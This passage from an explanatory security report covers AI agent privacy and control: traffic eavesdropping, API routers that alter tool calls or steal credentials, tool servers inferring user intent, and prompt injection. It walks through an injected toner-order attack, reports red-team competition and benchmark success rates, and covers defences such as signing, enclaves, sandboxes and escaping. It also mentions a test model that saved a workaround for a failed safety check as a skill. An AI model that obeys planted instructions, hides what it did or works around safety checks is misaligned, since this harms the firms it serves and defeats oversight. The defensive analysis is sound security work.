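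Small amounts of cover traffic have almost no effect. In the same simulations, adding up to 20% fake packets lowered the eavesdropper's accuracy by about two percentage points on average. Adding as many fake packets as real ones lowered it to between 12% and 39%, depending on the service and the topics.

The defences that providers have deployed do not protect many users. NetEcho examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors run themselves. In a medical app built on another company's model, for example, the provider may pad or batch its messages to the app's server, but that server unpacks them and streams the tokens one by one to the patient's browser. An eavesdropper near the patient sees this second connection. Zhang and colleagues identified the medical topic 92% of the time on a chatbot of this kind, compared with 73% when they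 watched GPT-4o's API directly.

They also tried to reconstruct entire conversations, but these results are weaker evidence of a leak than the topic results. They report an average success rate of 95%, counting any result at least 50% similar to the original as a success. The medical prompts followed a template, and the examples that the attack retrieved as a starting point already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. The finished reconstructions scored at most 0.96. On legal text, where prompts varied more, the score rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

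Microsoft advises users worried about eavesdropping to choose services that do not stream their replies. Waiting for a full reply is annoying in a chat, but nobody reads an agent's intermediate tool calls as they arrive, so the agent's host can request each reply in one piece with little inconvenience. An eavesdropper then sees the total size of each reply but not the lengths of its tokens.

The number and timing of the calls remain visible, and hiding them takes a lot of resources. Sending data at a constant rate all day gives strong protection but wastes bandwidth and slows the work. For agents that browse from the user's machine, Jeong and colleagues tried running decoy prompts alongside the real one and steering the agent away from websites that would reveal what the prompt was about. These measures made the attack 29% less effective on average, with little loss in the quality of the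 agent's reports, but each decoy prompt costs roughly as much to run as a real one. A VPN would hide the destinations from the internet provider, but the VPN company could see them. The sizes and timing of packets may also still form a recognisable pattern.

An ordinary firm would probably do best to turn off streaming first, then choose a provider that pads its traffic, and then use a VPN if the list of websites the agent visits is sensitive. Sending traffic at a constant rate is hard to justify unless someone is likely to be eavesdropping. None of these measures stops an attacker who tricks the agent into sending data out.

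### Defenders who read the same traffic

Security teams would like to use these leaks to see what agents are doing on the company network without reading employees' messages. Li, Gao and colleagues (*ANT*, 2026) released a data set for this purpose in October. It contains 3,114 recorded agent runs, covering ordinary work and deliberate misuse. They tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods on it.

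All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but labeling every run harmless would have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious runs. Four of them detected nearly every attack on a web application, which involves a lot of scanning, but no cases of writing malicious code or trying to escape a sandbox. Those two activities produce network traffic that looks like ordinary programming. The best method was right 72.7% of the time when sorting runs into five kinds of work.

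ANT covers only traffic already known to come from agents. A company looking for agents that its staff have installed without permission must first work out which traffic comes from agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that behaviour alone cannot show this, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program communicating with a service unrelated to AI. A network monitor also cannot identify which program opened a connection, and it misses laptops outside the office and models that run locally.

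Their own detector therefore runs on each Windows computer and checks the identity of the remote service as well as what the program does. They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and a handful of ordinary programs. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin, while the detector flagged none and found each agent in most of its runs. It did worse with agents that were only occasionally active, detecting them in about a third of its scans. When a provider shared its delivery network with other companies, the detector could identify the connection only for the one to five minutes that Windows kept the provider's name.

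## Intermediaries that can read or alter an agent's traffic

Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to any of several providers. TLS encrypts the connection between two machines, so this traffic needs two connections, one between the agent and the router and one between the router and the provider. The router decrypts each request, chooses a provider, and encrypts the request again for the second connection. It also decrypts and re-encrypts each response on the way back. Inside the router everything is in plain text, including the standing instructions, the history, any passwords in the tool results, and the model's tool calls.

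The developer enters the router's address in the agent's settings, so the router's operator does not have to break in. Developers do this to use one key for every provider, to pay less, to switch automatically when a provider fails, or to reach a model that its provider does not sell in their country. Routers also buy access from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on a study of routers, describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler uses the commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards the requests to the company that runs the model. All four can read the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

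### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones. They ran a coding agent in a sandbox, sent its traffic through each router, and executed every tool call that came back, watching for suspicious connections and file changes. They also exposed Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet to the routers to see whether anyone would use them.

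| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, add the last two rows together and count 18 routers that abused credentials. The true number could be higher, because a router that copied a credential without using it would not appear in the table. Tampering is also easy to miss. One of the two routers in the second row tampered only after a client had sent 50 requests, and the other only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking.

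The paid sample is too small to show that paid routers are safer than free ones. If paid routers abused credentials as often as free ones, there would be about a 28% chance of finding no abusers in a sample of 28. The routers came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not cover routers sold to large companies.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, published in November, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers from a more respectable part of the market. All had public websites and prices, and most had to accept credit cards or PayPal. The researchers confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses. This is mildly reassuring, but if 2% of such routers tampered with code, a sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The researchers sent separate, harmless requests and never executed the results, so they could have missed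 attacks that depend on long sessions or on credentials.

The researchers did find four routers that returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them. None did so in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, and the cause is unknown. A host that executes every tool call it receives would have run them, so hosts should check each call against the permissions they set.

A trustworthy router can also forward traffic to an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's routing chains began to use them. The decoys received 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

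### Why altering a tool call is worse than reading it

A router's operator might read the office assistant's traffic to learn what a supplier charges, or could change the account number in a payment so that the host sends the firm's money to the wrong account. The altered call arrives in the correct format, and the host has no original to compare it with. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, consider coding agents the clearest case, because their tools run commands on the developer's machine with the developer's authority.

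An attacker who hides instructions in a web page has to get the model to follow them. A router's operator can write the tool call directly, so training the model to resist manipulation does not help against this attack.

To measure how often coding agents stop such calls, Fu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from three programming tasks and inserted one of 400 malicious tool calls into each run. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of them in any of the permission modes tested. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through the prompt, so the host still executed the inserted calls. Automatic review failed too, because the review requests went through the same router. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person repeatedly approves actions, so it did not measure how many of the calls a person would have caught.

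The user might not notice anything wrong afterwards. In tests of Claude Code with four different models, the inserted calls lowered the task completion rate by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

Two additional checks helped somewhat. A list of approved websites and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router inserted them. A second model that reviewed each call over a direct connection stopped 39% to 64%. In Liu and colleagues' main test, a similar list blocked every attack and wrongly blocked only 1% of harmless commands. But all of those attacks involved the downloads or installations that the list checks, and an attacker who knew about the list got past it every time. Fu and colleagues' attacks also included edits that introduced bugs, which the list was not designed to catch.

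A narrower check can work better. For example, comparing account numbers with the firm's own supplier records would also catch a number that a router had changed.

### Tool servers that do their job and listen

Encryption does not hide a tool call from the company that runs the tool, because that company is the intended recipient. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang et al., 2025) studies how much such a company could learn if it were "honest but curious", meaning that it carries out every request correctly but also analyses what it receives. The tools in the study use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The server has the tool's description and the arguments and results of each call, but it never receives the user's original request.

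IntentMiner uses a language model to work out a user's request from the agent's tool calls. For each call, the model first guesses the user's purpose from the tool's name and description. It then refines the guess using the arguments and checks it against the result. It combines the guesses from all the calls into one statement of what the user wanted.

Yao and colleagues tested this on ToolACE, a synthetic collection of conversations, 1,043 of which include tool calls. Three other models judged whether each guess matched the user's request. The match rate ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which model guessed. The paper's headline figure of "over 85%" applies only to the best guesser, Gemini 2.5. The analysis used about 1,000 tokens per request, so a company could afford to run it on every customer.

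These results probably overstate what one company could learn from a typical agent. The test sends all of a task's calls to one server, whereas the office assistant's searches, emails and orders go to different companies. ToolACE also contains few sensitive requests.

But some tool calls reveal so much that the server has little left to infer. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an agent asks a diet tool for recommendations and lists the user's high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes in the arguments. More inference is needed in their financial example, where an agent retrieves a bank's quarterly report, calculates the bank's returns and assesses its credit risk. IntentMiner infers from these calls that the user may be planning to invest in the bank or lend to it.

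### Logs and stored histories

A router or tool server can store everything it receives and still return correct answers, so a customer cannot detect the storage by testing the service. One stored request may reveal a whole session, because the host resends the history with each call.

Logs can also expose traffic to people outside the chain of companies the user pays. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in groups that router operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens through the key, which exposed more than seven Codex sessions to the researchers.

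A firm that runs its own router doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it must protect a machine that holds all its provider keys. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, that let any logged-in user make the router send those keys to a destination the user chose. The developers fixed the flaw in August 2026. Fu and colleagues report that in March of that year, malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on a public software repository and collected users' credentials.

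A log can also help a firm find out after an incident what a bad router saw. Liu and colleagues tested one, kept on the user's side, that records each request and response. But this log is another copy of the traffic, so the firm should remove secrets before storing it and keep it where the router cannot reach it.

### Defences and what they assume

The simplest defence against routers is to connect directly to the provider. This assumes the provider is honest, and it gives up the router's discounts and automatic switching. It is the best choice for most firms that can buy access directly. A firm that needs a router should at least choose an operator it could sue.

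**Signed responses** let the client detect changes made along the way. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) gives a detailed design. The provider computes hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the request it received and the response it sends, then signs both hashes. The client computes the same hashes from what it sent and received. If a router has changed either message, the hashes will not match. The client can also include a random number in its request to help detect reuse of an old signed response.

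Streaming complicates this because the response arrives in pieces. AEX keeps a running hash, *h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ), where *c*ᵢ is the hash of piece *i* and its position, and ‖ joins two values. The starting value *h*₀ depends on the request. Removing, changing or reordering any piece therefore changes the final value, which the provider signs. An agent should not execute a tool call until it has received a signature that covers the call.

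Signing only works if the provider takes part, and Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. The client has to reject unsigned responses, since a router could otherwise remove the signature. It also has to know whose signature to trust, since a router could alter a response and sign it with its own key. Signatures also don't stop a router from reading the traffic.

**Attested enclaves** address both reading and alteration. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that handles plain text only inside an enclave:

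1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that runs in the enclave. The client reviews the code, rebuilds the program and records its hash.
2. At the start of a session, the hardware signs a statement of which program the enclave is running. This is called attestation.
3. A small program on the client's machine compares the hashes and sends nothing unless they match.
4. The enclave decrypts the request and forwards its contents unchanged to one of a fixed set of providers. The operator receives token counts for billing but not the text.

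AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The same software without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for 2.0. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, and opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Calls to real models took about a second, so few users would notice the delay.

The design assumes that the hardware is secure, the provider is honest, and someone has reviewed the code properly. The code that handles plain text is 851 lines long, short enough to review in practice. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which may be enough to infer some of their content.

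AEGIS also leaves the operator to choose which account handles a request and to keep the billing records. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, describe an enclave router that handles more of these tasks. The client specifies which providers and models it will accept, when the router may switch between them, and at what prices. After each response, the enclave signs a record of the route and the charge. The router added less than 0.442 milliseconds of delay for 95% of requests, but that test measured the software path, so the figure is not comparable with AEGIS's. A prototype in a real enclave completed 30 requests.

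Signatures and enclave routers do not stop a tool server from snooping on the data it receives. The practical defence is to send tools less data. A diet tool may need the user's preference for low-sodium food but not the reason for it, and a toner supplier does not need the firm's budget. This defence assumes that the tool works with less information and that the agent can reliably tell what to leave out. Sending less data also limits what a router can read. For example, a password kept in the host and out of the context never reaches the router.

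Yao and colleagues suggested three other defences against tool servers but did not test them. One is to have the server compute on encrypted data, which would not suit a shop that needs to know what to deliver. Another is to send calls through a trusted anonymising service, which adds another intermediary. The third is to mix in misleading requests, which costs money and may only confuse the server.

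### Is a provider that keeps logs an eavesdropper?

Suppose the firm's contract lets its model provider keep requests for 30 days to investigate abuse. Whether this counts as eavesdropping depends on the threat model. The usual internet threat model places the attacker between the two ends of a connection. The provider is one of those ends, so under that model keeping the requests is not eavesdropping. Liu and colleagues also assume an honest provider, as do Xie and colleagues.

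In Yao and colleagues' threat model, a tool server can learn about the user from what it receives. They apply the model only to tool servers, but a provider that does its job and keeps what it receives has the same opportunity. A contract may limit what the provider does with that information, but it does not reduce what the provider could learn.

The legal definition of confidentiality depends on authorisation, so keeping the logs to investigate abuse is acceptable, but an employee who reads them out of curiosity violates confidentiality. It can also be unclear whose permission is needed, because the firm agreed to the logging but a supplier who emailed it a confidential quote did not.

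The right defences depend on the threat model. If the firm trusts its provider, signed responses and enclave routers can protect the traffic on its way to the provider. If it does not, neither helps, because both deliver the full text to the provider, so the firm would have to send less or run a model on its own machines. If it trusts the provider but worries that someone might steal the logs, it should negotiate a shorter retention period.

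## Control of inputs: who can instruct the agent

Signatures and encryption can show that a message arrived unaltered from whoever sent it, but not whether the agent should follow the instructions in it. The toner supplier's web page can reach the office assistant intact, over an encrypted connection, and still contain a sentence meant to redirect the assistant.

### Input validation and the prepared statement

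Programs traditionally rely on input validation, which checks that each piece of data has the expected type, length and format before it is used. An order form can reject a quantity of minus three or a postcode of forty letters. This works well for fields with a narrow purpose, and an agent's host should still use it for those. But an email with a genuine sender, a harmless attachment and perfect spelling can still contain a request for the assistant to change a supplier's bank details. No format check will reject it, because requests are a normal part of email.

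Databases once had a similar problem. Programs query them in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds each query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it, which is called SQL injection. Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, prevent this. The program first sends the query with a blank where the name will go, and the database works out the query's structure. The program then supplies the name, which the database treats as a value whatever characters it contains.

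A language model has no equivalent of that first step. The host can put a web page between tags that label it as untrusted, but the model receives the tags in the same stream as everything else. The label may make the model less likely to obey instructions in the page, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore them.

A name typed into a form should never change which query a database runs, but an agent needs the data it reads to influence what it does. For example, the price on a supplier's page should affect what an assistant orders. A barrier that stopped the page from affecting the assistant's actions would also make the page useless.

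### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued in December 2025 that security staff should stop treating the two problems as alike. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The argument runs as follows:

1. Injection flaws arise when a system runs data as an instruction.
2. The lasting cures enforce a separation that already exists in the system. A database engine really does process queries and values differently.
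3. Current language models have no such separation. They only predict the next token from the text so far.
4. Detecting attacks, training models to prefer their real instructions and marking untrusted text are all attempts to add a separation to a technology that lacks one.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection.
6. Developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and try to make attacks rarer and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, it may be a poor use for a language model.

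Hardy could fix the original confused deputy, the compiler at Tymshare, by tying each permission to a particular file. David C thinks no similar fix exists for a language model.

The description of how models work is hard to dispute, though it might not hold for a future design with a separate channel for instructions. The inference from how a model works to how well a defence can perform is weaker. A model without built-in separation might still learn to tell instructions from data so reliably that the remaining failures hardly matter. Human clerks have no built-in separation either, yet firms let them handle post that may include fraudulent letters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic headline, but it also mentions OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

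The best answer to this objection is that a prepared statement works on every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while a learned habit fails at some rate. Testers measure that rate on the attacks they have, but real attackers choose their own. The objection therefore holds only if the failure rate stays low against attackers who adapt.

David C also worries about timing. SQL injection was publicly known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. Companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way.

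### How an injection reaches the toner order

An indirect prompt injection against the office assistant could go like this:

1. A supplier adds a passage to a product page, perhaps in text too faint for people to notice. It is written for AI assistants and poses as a purchasing rule.
2. The manager asks for cheaper toner. The model requests a web search and then the supplier's page, and the host carries out both calls, as it should.
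3. The host copies the page, including the passage, into the context.
4. If the passage sways the model, it emits an order for six boxes at €80 each instead of two. The total is €480, which is below the €500 limit, so the host places the order.
5. The model tells the manager that it has found a cheaper supplier and ordered the toner.

The supplier did not break into any system, and the ordinary software all worked as intended. The final message may be true but incomplete, so the manager has no reason to investigate until the boxes arrive.

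### Memory, tool descriptions and skills

That attack ends with the session unless the passage also leads the assistant to save a new "preferred supplier" in its notes. In later sessions, the assistant may trust the note more than it trusted the page, because the note looks like the firm's own record. Hosts can reduce this risk by storing the origin of every note and asking a person before saving anything about payments.

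Tool descriptions give attackers another lasting way to instruct the agent, because the tool's supplier writes them and the model reads them on every call. A malicious description can influence how the model uses the firm's other tools, even if the model never calls the malicious one. An MCP server can also change its descriptions after the firm has approved them. To catch this, a host can store a hash of each approved description and refuse to load a changed one until someone has read it. A signature would not replace this check, because it proves only who wrote the description.

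Skills are files of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for them. A firm might install one for filing expenses. The model is supposed to follow skills, so an attacker who writes one does not have to trick it into mistaking data for instructions. Training the model to ignore commands in web pages will not prevent this, so firms should vet skills as carefully as software. Agents can also write skills. Anthropic found one case in which a test version of a model saved a workaround for a failed safety check as a new skill.

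### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a competition that provides the best public evidence on how often injections work. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and US government institutes that test AI. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

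The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. The main results leave out four scenarios from a trial round. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant could write part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In one example, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant had to write text in a marketing email that would make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

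An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply did not give the attack away. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply. Seven scenarios used only the program, so concealment did not count in those.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

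The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the attack in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply concealed the attack in only 23.7% of cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. A reply that reveals the attack helps the office manager only if there is still time to cancel the order.

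In other ways, the rules favored attackers. Participants could see the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A real toner supplier would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

That seems too strong, because the rates are averages that include beginners' attempts and every draft participants tried. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging after seeing how the agent responded, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than average. The Arena also did not measure attacks that take several turns, so it provides little evidence about poisoned notes.

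Many attacks worked on more than one model. Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 succeeded on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, with only small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If an attack is good enough, the attacker may not need to know which model the office assistant uses.

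### Success rates in the second half of 2026

Gray Swan has turned the strongest attacks from later rounds of the competition into a benchmark. Developers report their results in system cards, the test reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, used 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, added nine scenarios and used 1,804 attacks in total. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

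The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | July set | September set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

On a single attempt, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1%. Against Opus 5 it was 0.2% on the July set and 0.4% on the September set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November, so these figures do not apply to the company's newest model.

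All three models with results on both sets did worse on the later one, and the rates for the two Claude models more than doubled. The test setup had also changed, because safety classifiers now passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as they do for ordinary users. But Anthropic found no sign that this made the models easier to attack on this benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks are the more likely cause.

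The comparison between companies is rougher. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection and GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic also leaves out models that participants attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody developed these attacks against the Claude models in the table.

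Attack success rates from different tests are not comparable. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the Arena and 2.5% of the time when Gray Swan reran attacks that had succeeded there. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

### What 15 attempts add

If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the measured figure is 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, since even 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

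The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. OpenAI notes that the benchmark's figures are averages across scenarios. If *pᵢ* is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario *i*, the chance of success within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all scenarios. Suppose attacks on Opus 5 never worked in 27 of the 28 scenarios and worked 5.6% of the time in the other one. The average for one attempt would still be 0.2%. With fifteen attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 58% in the weak scenario and zero in the rest, for an average of 2.1%.

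The real results may be less lopsided than this, but any unevenness makes the figure lower than it would be with equal chances. Other tests show the same gap. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, and those for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards come from VentureBeat.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If equal and independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
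| Opus 5, July set | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July set | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The gap is only partly reassuring. If the firm's use of its assistant resembles the weak scenario in the example, its risk over 15 attempts is 58%, not the average of 2%. An attacker can also send the same email to many firms. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who sent it once to each of a thousand firms would succeed about twice on average.

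### Marking, training and detection

Marking untrusted text is the simplest defence. The host puts the text between tags or alters it, for example by placing a special character between words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. David C cites Microsoft research that found such methods make injection harder. But a determined attacker can imitate the marks, and fake formatting was among the more effective strategies in the Arena against both Claude and GPT models. Marks that change unpredictably with each request are harder to fake, but they still work only if the model ignores instructions in the marked text.

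OpenAI uses adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red generates attacks and the model learns to resist them while still completing its legitimate task. The model also learns that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and that text from third parties cannot redirect the task. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan's benchmark also showed a large improvement, but attackers still had an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts. OpenAI's tests used the attacker that its training method is built around, so Gray Swan's benchmark is probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

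Detectors examine incoming text separately from the model. The simplest detectors look for known phrases, but David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Detection is difficult because the same words can be an attack or a routine message. For example, a request to pay an invoice by Friday is normal from the firm's landlord but fraudulent from someone posing as the landlord.

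Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest protection, combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In a July test of agents that use a web browser, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The Decoder's headline is based on this result.

That zero is largely due to the safeguards. Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, went from 29.7% without safeguards to zero with auto mode. Because part of auto mode controls outputs, the result does not show that the models can reliably recognise injections. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. In September, Anthropic repeated the test with 110 scenarios. No attack got past auto mode on Fable 5.1, and one did on Fable 5. The testers had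 developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes a weaker test over time because developers learn to defend against it while real attackers change their methods. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Anthropic's September card shows how large the difference can be. It reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its own attempts. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on a wider range of attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended reasoning on.

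| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

A firm choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 based on the earlier attacker would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker. Probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths but made little difference for Sonnet 5. Even with probes, at least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded in every scenario.

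The results for Fable 5.1 also show how one safeguard can weaken another. The model's misuse classifier sent about 64% of requests to the older Opus 4.8. The stronger version of Shade succeeded only in those requests, and in none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks sent to Opus 4.8, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

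Anthropic considers this test much easier for attackers than real life, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it used for the test. A real attacker does not know the details of the target, and repeated failures may attract attention, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls. But an attacker can also buy the same agent product and practise in an imitation of a small firm's office, which leaves no trace in the victim's logs.

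The falling rates on Gray Swan's benchmark show that models can learn to resist a large share of known attacks, more than David C's description of their design might suggest. But resistance that looked nearly complete mostly disappeared against an attacker that had trained longer. On present evidence, David C is right that a firm should not count on the model to recognise every injection. The firm should choose the office assistant's tools on the assumption that a successful attacker could use any of them directly.

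## Control of outputs: limiting what the agent can do

If the office assistant follows a planted instruction, the damage depends on what its output can do. Some of the output is text to display, and the rest is tool calls for the host to carry out.

### Text that other software interprets

A terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, displays text and executes control codes. These are short sequences of characters that change a colour, move the cursor or, in some terminals, write to the clipboard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack called Terminal DiLLMa, in which a prompt injection caused a command-line tool built on a language model to output such codes. The terminal executed them, so the attacker could alter the clipboard or send data out.

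A similar attack took over accounts on DeepSeek's website. The attacker supplied a text file containing an encoded script and an instruction to decode it. When a victim's account processed the file, the script ran in the victim's browser and sent the attacker the token that kept the victim logged in.

Websites that display visitors' comments have long faced the same problem, and the standard remedy is output escaping. Before software displays text from an untrusted source, it removes any characters with a special meaning or replaces them with harmless equivalents. For example, a web page replaces the angle bracket that would open a script with a code that displays as an angle bracket, and a command-line tool removes control codes. Developers can apply the same remedy to agents by treating the model's reply as untrusted text, regardless of why the model wrote it.

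Escaping works because browsers and terminals, unlike language models, follow a fixed grammar, so a developer can list every character with a special meaning. The main difficulty is that one reply may be displayed in several places. A product name that starts with an equals sign is harmless on a web page, but a spreadsheet may run it as a formula. Each program therefore has to escape the text for its own display.

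### Sandboxes and permissions

Escaping cannot make a tool call safe, because a tool call is meant to have an effect. An unwanted order for six boxes of toner contains no suspicious characters to escape, so the defender has to limit which effects are possible.

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files and write inside the project folder, but has no network access by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work inside it largely without asking. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses which folder the agent can reach and can let it read and write files there but not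 delete them. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so code running inside cannot leak them.

A sandbox controls which resources an agent can reach, but not what it may do with them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent with permissions that specified which part of a booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may give the tool, how much of the result the model receives, and how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent.

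A policy for the office assistant might look like this:

| Tool | Allowed | Needs a person's approval | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Searching and reading | – | Deleting, forwarding, changing filters |
| Web | Searching and reading public pages | – | Logging in, submitting forms |
| Outgoing email | Messages to staff | Messages to anyone else | – |
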